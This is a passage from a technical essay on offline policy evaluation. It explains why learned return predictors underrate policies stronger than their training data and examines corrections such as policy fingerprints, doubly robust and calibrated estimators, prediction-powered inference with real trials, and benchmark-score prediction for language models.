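where $U$ is a neural network. The probe states start as random noise. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, training can adjust them together with the weights of $U$, which moves them towards situations where a policy's action is informative about its return.

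For a linear policy, the fingerprint multiplies the policy's weights by a matrix of probe states. The first layer of a network that takes the raw weights as input can do the same multiplication, which explains why fingerprints and raw weights worked about equally well for linear policies. For policies with hidden layers, the fingerprint has the advantage of being much shorter. The control policies of Faccio and colleagues had about 70,000 weights, while 200 probe states produce only 200 numbers for each dimension of the action. The fingerprint also stays the same when hidden units change order, and it can be used to compare policies with different architectures.

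A few probe states are sometimes enough to represent a policy. Faccio and colleagues tested this on *Swimmer*, in which a simulated worm moves forward by bending its joints. They recorded a near-optimal policy's actions in three learned probe states and trained a new network to reproduce only those actions. The new policy had a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. On *Hopper*, a one-legged robot, five probe states were enough for a return of 2,200. *Walker2d* seems to need more, because a predictor there needed at least 50 probe states before its policies had returns over 2,000.

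These probe states came from training runs that included strong policies. A predictor trained only on landers that crash is unlikely to place a probe state just above the pad, because those landers rarely get there under control. Two policies that differ only in their last burn could then have nearly the same fingerprint and so receive nearly the same prediction.

### Matching distances between policies

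Zhang and colleagues trained their encoder $f_\psi$ with an alignment loss, which makes distances between policies' representations match distances between the policies themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\Big[\big(\lVert f_\psi(\pi) - f_\psi(\pi')\rVert_2 - \eta\, d(\pi,\pi')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $d$ is a distance based on actions, transitions or values, and $\eta$ sets the scale. The loss for each pair of training policies is zero if their representations are $\eta\, d(\pi,\pi')$ apart.

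They estimated $d$ from recorded episodes with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples without fitting a distribution to either. For samples $x, x'$ from one policy and $y, y'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where the kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ is close to 1 for similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones. In the value-based version, the samples contain the returns that each policy earned.

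Zhang and colleagues attribute the value-based representation's lower errors to its relevance to the task, but the way it arranges policies may also help. Suppose two weak landers approach the pad from opposite sides and both earn −150, while a third approaches from the left and earns 0. An action-based representation would place the two that approach from the left close together, whereas a value-based one would place the two with equal returns close together and the third farther away. If weak policies line up in order of return, a strong policy could lie further along the same line. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true relation is linear, and this arrangement would make the relation between a policy's representation and its return nearly linear.

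Nothing guarantees such a line. If two policies always earn fixed returns that differ by $\Delta$, the MMD between those returns is

$$\sqrt{2\big(1 - e^{-\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}\big)}.$$

This is close to $\Delta/\sigma$ for small differences, but it is only 0.89 at $\Delta = \sigma$ and never exceeds 1.41. With a small $\sigma$, policies with very different returns would all be about equally far apart and would no longer lie along a line. The encoder must also place a strong policy correctly from its weights after learning only from weak policies.

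Value-based distances also provide no information about rewards missing from the training data. In the earlier example of two lander tasks with different landing bonuses, training policies that never land safely would be the same distances apart in both tasks, so the estimator would still predict the same value in both for a policy that lands.

### Following the gradient of a low prediction

In the pole-balancing experiment, Harb and colleagues ran each training policy for 100 episodes. They trained their Policy Evaluation Network to predict the share of episodes in each of 41 return buckets. Its loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the observed ones.

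They then froze the network and improved the weights $\theta$ of new policies by gradient ascent, with step size $\beta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \beta\,\nabla_\theta \hat{J}(\theta_t).$$

With fingerprints, 400 gradient steps brought policies with a hidden layer close to the maximum return of 100, although no training policy averaged more than 30. The network's highest return bucket may have been well above 30, because a policy that averages 30 can have a few much better episodes. If that bucket was still far below 100, the network must have underestimated the final policies, even though they were found by following its gradient.

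A predictor can do this because gradient ascent depends on how predictions change, not on how high they are. Write the prediction as $\hat{J} = J + e$, where $e$ is the error. A small step along $\nabla\hat{J}$ changes the true return by about

$$\beta\,\nabla J \cdot \nabla\hat{J} = \beta\big(\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 + \nabla J\cdot\nabla e\big).$$

The error $e$ affects the search only through its gradient. If a predictor is 100 points too low for every policy, $\nabla e$ is zero and the search is unaffected. If the predictions follow $\hat{J} = 0.16 + 0.2J$, as in the earlier calibration example, the gradient of $\hat{J}$ has the right direction but is a fifth of its proper length. For pole balancing, Harb and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant shortening would make almost no difference.

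The predicted gradient can point in the wrong direction if the prediction error changes quickly with the policy's weights. Suppose a policy has two weights, and the true gradient is $(3, 1)$. If the error's gradient is $(-2, 1)$, the predicted gradient is $(1, 2)$. Its dot product with the true gradient is 5, so a small step along it still improves the policy. If the error's gradient is $(-4, 1)$, the predicted gradient is $(-1, 2)$, the dot product is −1, and the step makes the policy worse. A predictor with small but rapidly changing errors can therefore be less useful for improving a policy than one that is far too low everywhere. Because a policy can improve even when the predicted returns are wrong, a successful search is weak evidence that they are accurate.

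Harb and colleagues trained the network on 20 random policies for a task with two states and two actions, where they could calculate the exact gradients. The network's gradients were close to the exact ones except in a few places near the edges of the policy space, and gradient ascent reached the best policy with either set. The training policies came from the whole space, so this was mostly a test of interpolation.

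On *Swimmer*, the network was trained on 2,000 policies, each run for 500 episodes. After 1,000 steps of ascent, all five new policies had higher returns than the published results of three standard learning algorithms, and the best earned about 250. The comparison favours the network in one respect, because standard algorithms discount later rewards, which leads to short-sighted policies on *Swimmer*. The network predicted undiscounted returns.

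Harb and colleagues describe the search as "zero-shot" because the gradient steps use no new data. But their algorithm runs the policy after each step to sample its return, and keeps the policy with the highest sampled return. A team that could not run the policies would have to decide when to stop without knowing whether the last step had helped.

Faccio and colleagues also went from near-random digit classifiers to about 65% accuracy by searching through a frozen predictor. In their other zero-shot test, they used a predictor trained on networks with two hidden layers to improve a linear policy, which reached a return of 345. The best policy in the training set had earned 360, so this test shows that fingerprints transfer between architectures, but it doesn't show that the predictor extrapolates to higher returns.

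### Running the improved policies and refitting

In their main experiments, Faccio and colleagues did not leave the predictor frozen. They repeated four steps:

1. Add random noise to the current policy's weights and run the noisy policy for one episode.
2. Store its weights and return.
3. Refit the predictor on a sample of the stored policies.
4. Adjust the current policy by gradient ascent on the predicted return.

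If the predictor overrates a policy, the next run reveals the error, and refitting can correct it. If it underrates a policy but still indicates the direction of improvement, the run adds a higher return to the training set. On the digit task, this loop produced more accurate classifiers than the frozen predictor did.

We can roughly calculate how the loop reduces underestimation. Suppose the highest return in the training set is $m$, and predictions for stronger policies start at $m$ and rise with slope $s$. The error for a policy with true return $J > m$ is then

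$$\hat{J} - J = -(1-s)(J - m).$$

With $s = 0.2$ and a true return of 1, the error is −0.64 when $m = 0.2$, −0.32 when $m = 0.6$ and −0.08 when $m = 0.9$. The error shrinks even if the predictor gets no better at extrapolating, because each round reduces how far it has to extrapolate.

*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) adds a second network to the loop, a generator $G$ that takes a desired return $c$ and produces the weights of a policy. A fingerprint-based predictor $\hat{J}$ estimates that policy's return, and training the generator minimises $\big(\hat{J}(G(c)) - c\big)^2$. The system, called GoGePo, then runs the generated policy and uses the measured return to refit both networks.

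The choice of $c$ controls how far each round extrapolates. A low command produces policies no better than the stored ones, while a very high command produces policies so unfamiliar that the predictor is unreliable. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues asked for 20 points more than the best return so far, which worked slightly better than asking for the best return itself.

When the predictor underestimates strong policies, a generated policy can exceed the return it was commanded to reach. Suppose predictions follow $\hat{J} = 0.16 + 0.2J$ and the best policy so far has a return of 0.2. A policy that matches a command of 0.22 in *predicted* return would have a true return of 0.30, exceeding the command by 0.08. If the predictor overestimated instead, the policy would fall short. In either case, provided that the generator meets its target, the measured return minus the command has the opposite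 sign to the predictor's error. A team could use this difference to check the predictor in every round.

After training, GoGePo produced policies whose returns matched the commanded returns fairly well across the range on *Swimmer* and *Hopper*. On two other tasks, the achieved return jumped from low to high as the command rose. The predictor may still have been accurate on these tasks, because some tasks have few policies with intermediate returns, for instance when most of the reward comes from reaching a goal. GoGePo's final average return was 334 on *Swimmer* and 2,589 on *Hopper*. Augmented random search, which searches for better weights without a predictor, reached 342 and 2,340.

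Adding strong policies to a large set of weak ones may not change the fit much, so both systems sample recent policies more often. In GoGePo, a policy stored $x$ episodes ago has a weight of $1/x^{1.1}$, so one from 1,000 episodes ago has about a two-thousandth of the newest one's weight. In a test of GoGePo's design choices on *Hopper*, this weighting accounted for most of the performance gain. Each stored return is also noisy because it comes from a single episode. In a very random environment, the best return so far may be a lucky one, and a command 20 points above it could be higher than any policy's average return.

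The new training policies also resemble one another because they all come from the same search, so the regressor may still undervalue a strong policy that behaves quite differently from them.

The loop is not strictly offline, because every round runs policies whose values are still uncertain. GoGePo used 3 million steps of simulated interaction each on *Swimmer* and *Hopper*. That is practical in a simulator, but a hospital could not try thousands of treatment policies on patients. If a team can safely run the target policy many times, it can measure the return directly and doesn't need a regressor. The loop is most useful when a team has many candidates and can run only some of them, or when it can test moderately better policies before deciding whether to trust a much better one.

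### Behaviour embeddings and records of past results

*Lever* (2026) predicts returns from successor features, which summarise where a policy goes. If $\phi(s)$ lists measurable features of a state, the successor features are their expected discounted total,

$$\Psi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

In principle, this could help a regressor extrapolate. If the reward in each state is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$, then the return is $J(\pi) = w^\top\Psi_\pi$, and a linear regression that learned $w$ from weak policies would also be accurate for strong ones. But if one feature indicates a safe landing and no training policy lands safely, that feature is always zero in the training data, so the data contain no information about its weight.

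Lever uses gradient-boosted decision trees instead of a linear model. A decision tree divides its inputs at fixed thresholds and predicts a constant within each region. Once a feature passes the last threshold, the prediction stops changing, so tree models extrapolate poorly. They would probably predict similar returns for all policies well beyond the training range, making it hard to rank those policies or estimate their returns.

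This may matter less for Lever, because its training set includes the best checkpoint of each run along with middling and poor ones. It would matter most for policies that Lever builds by combining stored ones. In grid mazes, some of these did at least as well as the from-scratch policies left out of the training set, so they may have been stronger than anything the predictor had seen. But Lever has no performance split and doesn't report the predictor's signed error on these combined policies. It attributes the gap between the selected policies and the best available ones to mistakes in retrieval and ranking. Compressed predictions are one possible cause of that gap.

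The successor features of a new policy also have to be obtained. For combined policies, Lever generates trajectories when it can, and some of its strategies need access to the environment's dynamics. This is easy in a small maze, but it amounts to simulating the policy being evaluated.

*$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2026) estimates, before a language model answers a prompt, how likely the answer is to be correct. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state, and the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $V_0$ describes the policy by its record $C$, a set of earlier prompts and whether the model succeeded on each. An embedding model turns the prompts into vectors, and TabPFN, a network pretrained for prediction on small tables of data, predicts the chance of success on a new prompt $x$. When the language model improves, its record changes, so $V_0$ needs no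 retraining.

The record protects against the usual underestimate in a way that weights and fingerprints cannot. If a strong model solved 90 of 100 recorded prompts, its success rate on similar prompts is about 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03, however badly the training models did. But these results come from running the target policy, so $V_0$ is closer to a small live test than to off-policy evaluation. $V_0$ mainly has to predict which new prompts the model will solve.

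Zhang, Yao and colleagues worried that $V_0$ would rely too much on a model's overall success rate and ignore the prompt, which they call a shortcut. They therefore combined cross-entropy, an ordinary loss for predicted probabilities, with a ranking loss. For a prompt $x_i$ that the model solved and a prompt $x_j$ that it failed, the ranking loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x_i, C) - s(x_j, C)\big),$$

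where $s$ is the score that $V_0$ converts into a probability and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adding the same amount to every score for one model leaves this loss unchanged. The ranking loss therefore cannot correct a strong model's scores if they are all too low, and only the cross-entropy part penalises that error. For estimating a model's average success, the "shortcut" is also the most useful information in the record.

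The $V_0$ paper compared $V_0$ with a continually updated conventional value model on three language models as reinforcement learning improved them. $V_0$ had a lower squared calibration error for two of the models (0.072 against 0.113, and 0.099 against 0.140) and tied at 0.098 for the third. These figures do not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, or early checkpoints from later, stronger ones. They also don't isolate policies stronger than any that $V_0$ trained on, so they cannot establish whether it underestimates such policies. A follow-up, *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), uses $V_0$'s prediction as a prior and combines it with a small number of new rollouts, so the estimate no longer depends only on the policy's past record.

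## Correcting estimates with reweighting, recalibration and real rollouts

An analyst can also leave a learned estimator unchanged and correct its output, which requires comparing its predictions with observed outcomes. These outcomes can come from the log, reweighted to resemble the target policy's behaviour, or from a few real runs of the target policy. Logged outcomes can correct an underestimate if the weak policies at least occasionally did what the strong policy does. If they never did, only real runs will help.

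### The doubly robust estimator for one decision

Suppose an episode consists of a single decision. A learned model predicts a reward $\hat R(s,a)$ for each action, so its estimate of the target policy's value in state $s$ is $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\hat R(s,a)$. If $R(s,a)$ is the true average reward, the estimate falls short by

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)\big] = \sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\big[R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)\big].$$

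The right-hand side is an average over the behaviour policy's actions, so we can estimate it from the log. For a logged action with reward $r$, we multiply the model's observed error by the importance weight $\rho = \pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$ and add the result to the model's estimate:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big).$$

This is the doubly robust estimator. Its average equals the true value even if the model is wrong, provided that the analyst knows the weights and fitted the model on other data, and that the two policies overlap.

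If the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, the analyst has to estimate the weights too. With estimated weights $\hat\rho$, the bias is

$$\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,(\hat\rho-\rho)\,\big(R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)\big),$$

which is zero if either the weights or the model are right. The estimator's name comes from these two chances of being correct. If every weight is 10% too small, a tenth of the model's error remains.

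Suppose a lander just above the pad must decide whether to fire its engine. Firing earns 100 points and not firing earns −100. The behaviour policy fires one time in ten, and the target policy always fires. A model trained mostly on crashes predicts only 20 points for firing, so it undervalues the target policy by 80. A log of 1,000 decisions contains about 100 firings, each with an observed error of 80 and a weight of 10, because the target policy is ten times as likely to fire. The other 900 decisions have a weight of zero because the target policy would never make them. The average correction is $100 \times 10 \times 80 / 1{,}000 = 80$, and adding it to the model's prediction of 20 gives the true value of 100.

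The number of burns varies by chance, so the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 7.6 points, compared with 9.5 for importance sampling alone. If the model had predicted 90, the standard error would be below 1, because there would be much smaller errors to reweight.

Now suppose the behaviour policy never fires. Every logged decision has a weight of zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 20, however large the log. The usual standard error measures how much the corrected values vary across the log. Here they don't vary, so the standard error is zero even though the estimate is 80 points too low.

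### Longer episodes

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to longer episodes by applying the one-step correction at every step, starting from the end. With $\rho_t$ as the weight of the action at step $t$, the estimate from that step onwards is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}^{(t)} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}^{(t+1)} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Substituting each step into the one before gives, for a whole episode,

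$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}^{(0)} = \hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,(\rho_0\rho_1\cdots\rho_t)\,\big(r_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The first term is the learned value, which can come from FQE. The sum adds the one-step errors observed in the log, weighted to represent the target policy's path. FQE's total error is the sum of its one-step errors along that path, so the correction estimates this total and removes it.

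In the five-stage chain, FQE estimated the strong policy's chance of finishing at 0.33, when the true chance was 0.77. Correcting that Q-function with another 1,000 episodes of the weak policy adds 0.44 on average, about half of it at the last stage. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, half that of importance sampling. It is still noisy because only about 25 of the 1,000 episodes reach the last stage and choose the good action all five times, and each has a weight of 32.

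The correction needs episodes that weren't used to train the model. A flexible model's errors are smaller on its training data than elsewhere, so reusing that data would make the correction too small. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log at random, then using one part to fit the model and the other to correct it.

They also show that a good model reduces only the variance that comes from the behaviour policy's choice of actions. If rewards or transitions are random, the weights amplify that randomness even when the Q-function is perfect. When episodes are long, the correction also depends on very rare episodes, as importance sampling does. For the landing that takes ten burns in a row, it would leave the underestimate in place on nearly every actual log.

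### Switching between weights and the model

Switching estimators avoid very large weights. For a single decision, one version uses the weighted reward where the weight is at most some threshold $\tau$ and the model's prediction elsewhere:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{switch}} = \rho\, r\,\mathbf{1}[\rho\le\tau] + \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat R(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho(s,a)>\tau].$$

Other versions blend the two sources gradually, or cap the weights inside a doubly robust estimator.

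In the one-decision example, firing has a weight of 10. With $\tau = 20$, the estimator uses the log and is correct on average. With $\tau = 5$, it uses the model and returns the original estimate of 20. Actions have large weights when the target policy favours them and the behaviour policy rarely took them. When the target policy is much stronger, those actions may well be the reason for its strength, so a low threshold leaves them to the model, which has the least data on them. An analyst who chooses the threshold to reduce variance may therefore bring back the underestimate.

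### Matching predictions to one-step targets

Multiplying weights over many steps is what makes the sequential correction noisy. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a correction that uses only single steps. A value predictor $v$ is Bellman calibrated if

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R + \gamma v(S') \,\big|\, v(S)\big].$$

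Among states with the same predicted value, the prediction has to match the average one-step target, not the target in each separate state. To calibrate a predictor, the analyst

1. sorts the logged states into bins by their original predictions,
2. computes each state's one-step target under the target policy from the current predictions,
3. replaces every prediction in a bin with the bin's average target, and
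4. repeats steps 2 and 3 with the same bins until the predictions settle.

Because the log comes from another policy, step 2 uses importance weights, a model of the targets or a doubly robust combination of both.

Suppose a predictor predicts 40 points from states high above the pad and 50 from states just above it. Under the target policy, the craft earns 10 points in moving from the high states to the low ones, then 100 for landing. Without discounting, the first round changes the predictions to 60 and 100. The second round raises the prediction for the high states to 110, and both predictions are then correct.

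The method cannot separate states to which the original predictor gave the same value. Suppose the group just above the pad contains level craft, which earn 200 from there, and tilted craft, which earn nothing. If the log has equal numbers of each, the calibrated prediction for both is 100. A strong policy that always arrives level would earn 210 from high above the pad, but its calibrated estimate would still be 110.

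Van der Laan and Kallus bound the value error in a way that reflects this limit:

$$\lVert v - V^\pi\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathrm{Cal}(v) + \min_\theta \lVert \theta(v) - V^\pi\rVert\Big).$$

$\mathrm{Cal}(v)$ is the calibration error, which the procedure can reduce. The second term is the error of the best predictor whose only input is the original prediction, and no recalibration can reduce it. $C$ is a coverage term, like the one in FQE's error bound. The theory also requires bounded importance weights, so it doesn't apply where the target policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took.

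In simulations, calibration worked well when the predictions were informative but on the wrong scale. When FQE was stopped after four rounds, so its estimates omitted later rewards, calibration reduced the squared value error by about 22%. In another test, the training data came from a period with different rewards, and calibration on 100 recent transitions reduced the error by 37%.

The test closest to a performance split used a DOPE log from a medium-quality policy for the hopping robot, with eleven target policies of varying strength. In each of 20 random splits, van der Laan and Kallus used 60% of the trajectories to train a neural Q-function, 20% to calibrate it and 20% to test it. The best version of the method reduced the calibration error by 21.3%, but it reduced the absolute error of the policy values by only 2.2%. Both figures are averages over all eleven policies, so they don't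 show whether the estimates for the strongest ones improved. Van der Laan and Kallus also note that calibrating over logged state-action pairs doesn't guarantee an accurate value for the policy as a whole.

### Calibrated importance weights

A year later, *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) applied the idea to weights instead of values. A marginalized importance weight $w(s,a)$ is the share of the target policy's discounted visits that go to a state-action pair, divided by that pair's share of the log. The policy's value is the average of $w(s,a)\,r$ over the log, divided by $1-\gamma$. Each pair has one weight, so there is no need to multiply probability ratios across time steps.

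The weights must satisfy a balance condition. The target policy's visits to any group of pairs must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. Estimated weights often violate this condition. The 2026 method groups pairs by estimated weight and adjusts the weights until each group is balanced on average. The adjustments can't reverse the order of any two weights.

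The researchers tested the method with four existing weight estimators. They used twelve pairs of a log and a target policy from D4RL, a collection of simulated robot data, with two sample sizes and ten repetitions. They also used four behaviour policies on *InfiniteCartPole*, a version of pole balancing. The mean absolute error of the policy values fell from 2.99 to 0.710 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole. These are the errors for each weight estimator:

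| Weight estimator | D4RL, before | D4RL, after | CartPole, before | CartPole, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural FORE | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| SCOPE-RL MWL | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.0568 |

Calibration helped the three weaker estimators but harmed the best one, Neural FORE. On D4RL, uncalibrated Neural FORE was more accurate than any calibrated estimator. One of the twelve D4RL pairs, the expert policy for a running robot, accounts for nearly three quarters of the overall improvement, because its error fell from 20.1 to 0.179. Over the other eleven, the mean error fell by nearly half, from about 1.43 to 0.76.

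These experiments don't establish that calibrated weights correct underestimates of strong policies. D4RL's logs and target policies came in matched pairs, such as an expert log with an expert policy. On CartPole, the target policy differed from the four behaviour policies, but each behaviour policy gave every action a nonzero probability, and the reported error is an average over all four. Absolute errors also don't show whether the estimates were too low.

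The theory assumes that the log contains every state-action pair the target policy visits, with limits on how rare the important ones can be. Van der Laan and Kallus's results suggest why this matters. They measured the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the weighted log. Calibration reduced the value error by 80.8% where the effective sample size was at least half the size of the log, but raised the error by 16.8% where it was below a tenth. They suggest calibrating only in well-covered regions, but a much stronger policy may spend most of its time outside them.

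### A few real trials of the target policy

If a team can run the target policy a few times, it can measure the estimator's errors on that policy directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. They run the policy in $n$ real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, then in $N$ further simulated scenes. If $Y_i$ is the real score in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the estimate is

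$$\hat J_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f_i\big).$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 45% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 paired scenes, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds in 46% of the simulated trials and 80% of the real ones. Adding the difference, $0.80 - 0.46 = 0.34$, to the original 0.45 gives a corrected estimate of 0.79. The doubly robust estimator also adds average observed errors to a prediction, but here the errors need no importance weights because the target policy produced them. The corrected estimate is unbiased if the paired scenes are a random sample of the scenes of interest.

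The real trials alone would give an unbiased average of 0.80, so the simulator is useful only if it reduces the noise. With plenty of simulated scenes, the combined estimate has variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ for the real trials alone. It is therefore less noisy only if the correlation between real and simulated scores exceeds $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_Y)$, where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of the simulated and real scores. When these are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A simulator that scores every scene 0.3 too low is as useful as an accurate one, because a constant offset doesn't change the variance.

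The method also needs predictions that differ between scenes. A policy-to-return regressor predicts one number per policy, which cancels out of the formula and leaves only the average of the real trials. FQE predicts a separate value for each starting state, so it could replace the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues tested two robot policies on picking up and placing objects, both in real trials and in a hand-built physics simulator. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single toy tomato, and they tested it on many other objects. Its real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing without simulation would have needed for the same precision. The second policy was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose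 robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. Its scores correlated at 0.59, and the method needed over 20% fewer real trials.

In another test of $\pi_0$, limited to starting positions where it did well, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The real scores varied less than the simulator's errors. This could happen often with strong policies, because a policy that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation for a simulator to predict.

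The guarantee also depends on how the scenes were chosen. The real objects came from a set of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, while most of the simulated objects came from a separate library. If the two collections differ in difficulty, the correction measured on one may be wrong for the other.

### Correction lines fitted on weak policies

A team could try to correct the estimate for a strong policy without running that policy. It would fit a line to the predicted and true returns of several weak policies, then apply that line to the strong policy's prediction.

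The published WorldGym results show how badly this can go. For the three noisy versions of OpenVLA, whose success rates the simulator greatly overestimated, the best straight line is

$$\text{true rate} \approx -0.02 + 0.23 \times \text{simulated rate}.$$

OpenVLA without added noise had a simulated rate of 0.42 and a true rate of 0.67. The line converts the simulated rate to 0.08, which increases the underestimate from 0.25 to 0.59, because the line was fitted to policies that the simulator overestimated. Three policies are too few for a reliable line, but adding more policies of the same kind would not reveal that the simulator can also underestimate.

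Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any rising curve, but it can fail too. It is flat beyond the data, so here it could never output more than 0.09, the highest true rate among the noisy policies.

Recalibrating a policy-to-return regressor with a line fitted on weak policies will more likely leave every prediction unchanged. This happens if the regressor is accurate within its training range and predicts too low only above it, because the weak policies then show no error to correct. Fitting a better line would require measured returns from at least some stronger policies.

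### Predicting the scores of better language models

Researchers who evaluate language models have tested this kind of extrapolation on a large scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and running a large model on all of them can be expensive. Benchmark prediction tries to estimate a new model's score from its answers to a few of the questions and older models' results on all of them. The new model corresponds to the target policy, and the older models correspond to the training policies.

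*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods for estimating a new model's benchmark score from its answers to at most 50 questions. The comparison covers 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The simplest method averages the new model's results on 50 random questions, and its standard error is at most about 0.07 however strong the model is.

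The researchers first treated a random three quarters of the models as the older ones and predicted the scores of the rest. With this random split, a regression from the 50 answers to the full score reduced the average absolute error by 37% compared with the simple average. The best method reduced it by 42%, but it had to repeat that regression for 10,000 random sets of questions.

They then split the models by performance, fitting the methods on the weaker models and treating the best ones as new. Most methods no longer beat the simple average. On ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, a regression fitted on models below 80% accuracy still worked well for new models in that range but was much less accurate for better ones. Using 50 real results from the new model did not prevent this, because the regression's formula for turning those results into an estimate had been fitted on weaker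 models.

The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), an estimator of the doubly robust type. For each new model, it fits a regression on the 50 questions that predicts the model's result on a question from the older models' results on it. If $\hat s(z)$ is the prediction for question $z$ and $s(z)$ the real result, we can write the estimate as

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } z}\hat s(z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sampled } z}\big(s(z)-\hat s(z)\big),$$

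where the benchmark has $N$ questions and the new model has answered $n$ of them. This has the same structure as the robot estimate, with questions in place of scenes.

AIPW consistently beat the simple average, even for models better than those in the training data. The second sum corrects the regression with the new model's own results, so a poor regression makes the estimate noisier without making it systematically too low in large samples. But the gains were modest and shrank as the new models became more accurate than the old ones. The fractional reduction in variance is at most about the square of the correlation between predicted and real results, so a correlation of 0.5 would cut the variance by up to a quarter, and one of 0.2 by only 4%. A new model might, for example, solve half the questions that every older model failed. All those questions have the same record of failures, so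 the regression can't separate the ones the new model will solve from the ones it won't.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also found that the methods' errors grew as a new model's answers became less similar to the old models' answers, while the error of the simple average didn't depend on similarity. Their summary results are absolute errors, which show that predictions fail for stronger models but not that the predictions are too low. Methods that relied on patterns from weaker models lost their advantage. The only method that kept its advantage used measurements of its own errors on the new model.

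### When to give an interval or no estimate

A corrected estimate alone doesn't show how much data supports it. Jiang and Li describe two ways to put a confidence interval around a doubly robust estimate. A strict interval uses only the range of values the estimator could take, while the other kind is based on the normal distribution. In the one-decision example with 1,000 logged decisions, the weight of 10 widens that range to 2,000 points, so the strict 95% interval is about 100 ± 86. The normal interval is about 100 ± 15. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so analysts tend to use normal ones.

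The normal interval is risky when the important actions are rare. With ten logged decisions, about a third of logs would contain no burn, and the normal interval would then be 20 ± 0. If the behaviour policy never burns, even the strict interval is invalid, because it assumes overlap.

Where overlap fails, we can still bound the value if we know the range of possible returns. Let $u$ be the probability that the target policy, at some point in an episode, takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes in that state. Let $J_c$ be the part of the policy's value that comes from all other episodes. Both can be estimated from the log, because they concern only behaviour up to the first missing action. If returns lie between $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$, then

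$$J_c + u\,G_{\min} \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; J_c + u\,G_{\max}.$$

Suppose a robot policy takes a missing action in 10% of episodes and succeeds without one in 80% of all episodes. Its success rate is then between 0.80 and 0.90, apart from sampling error, and that range may be precise enough for a decision. But if every safe landing needs a burn that the log lacks, $u$ is close to 1 for a policy that lands safely, and the interval covers almost the whole range of returns. Badithela and colleagues point out that an interval from 0 to 1 for a success rate is always valid but provides little insight. It is then more useful to name the missing action instead of estimating the value, so that the team knows what to test.

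An analyst also needs a rule for when to withhold an estimate. One reason to withhold it is a low effective sample size, since calibration made the D4RL estimates worse in that case. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), another study of benchmark prediction, estimates how reliable a predicted score is from the disagreement between predictors and from features of the benchmark and the model. Such disagreement can justify withholding an estimate, but predictors may also agree because they share a bias.

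An interval can also keep a team from rejecting a good policy for lack of data. The team can accept a policy if the whole interval lies above the required return, reject it if the whole interval lies below, and run real trials otherwise. For example, if a lander policy must score 200 points and the log gives an interval from 60 to 280, the team would test the policy under controlled conditions. With only a point estimate of 120 from the same log, the team would have rejected the policy.
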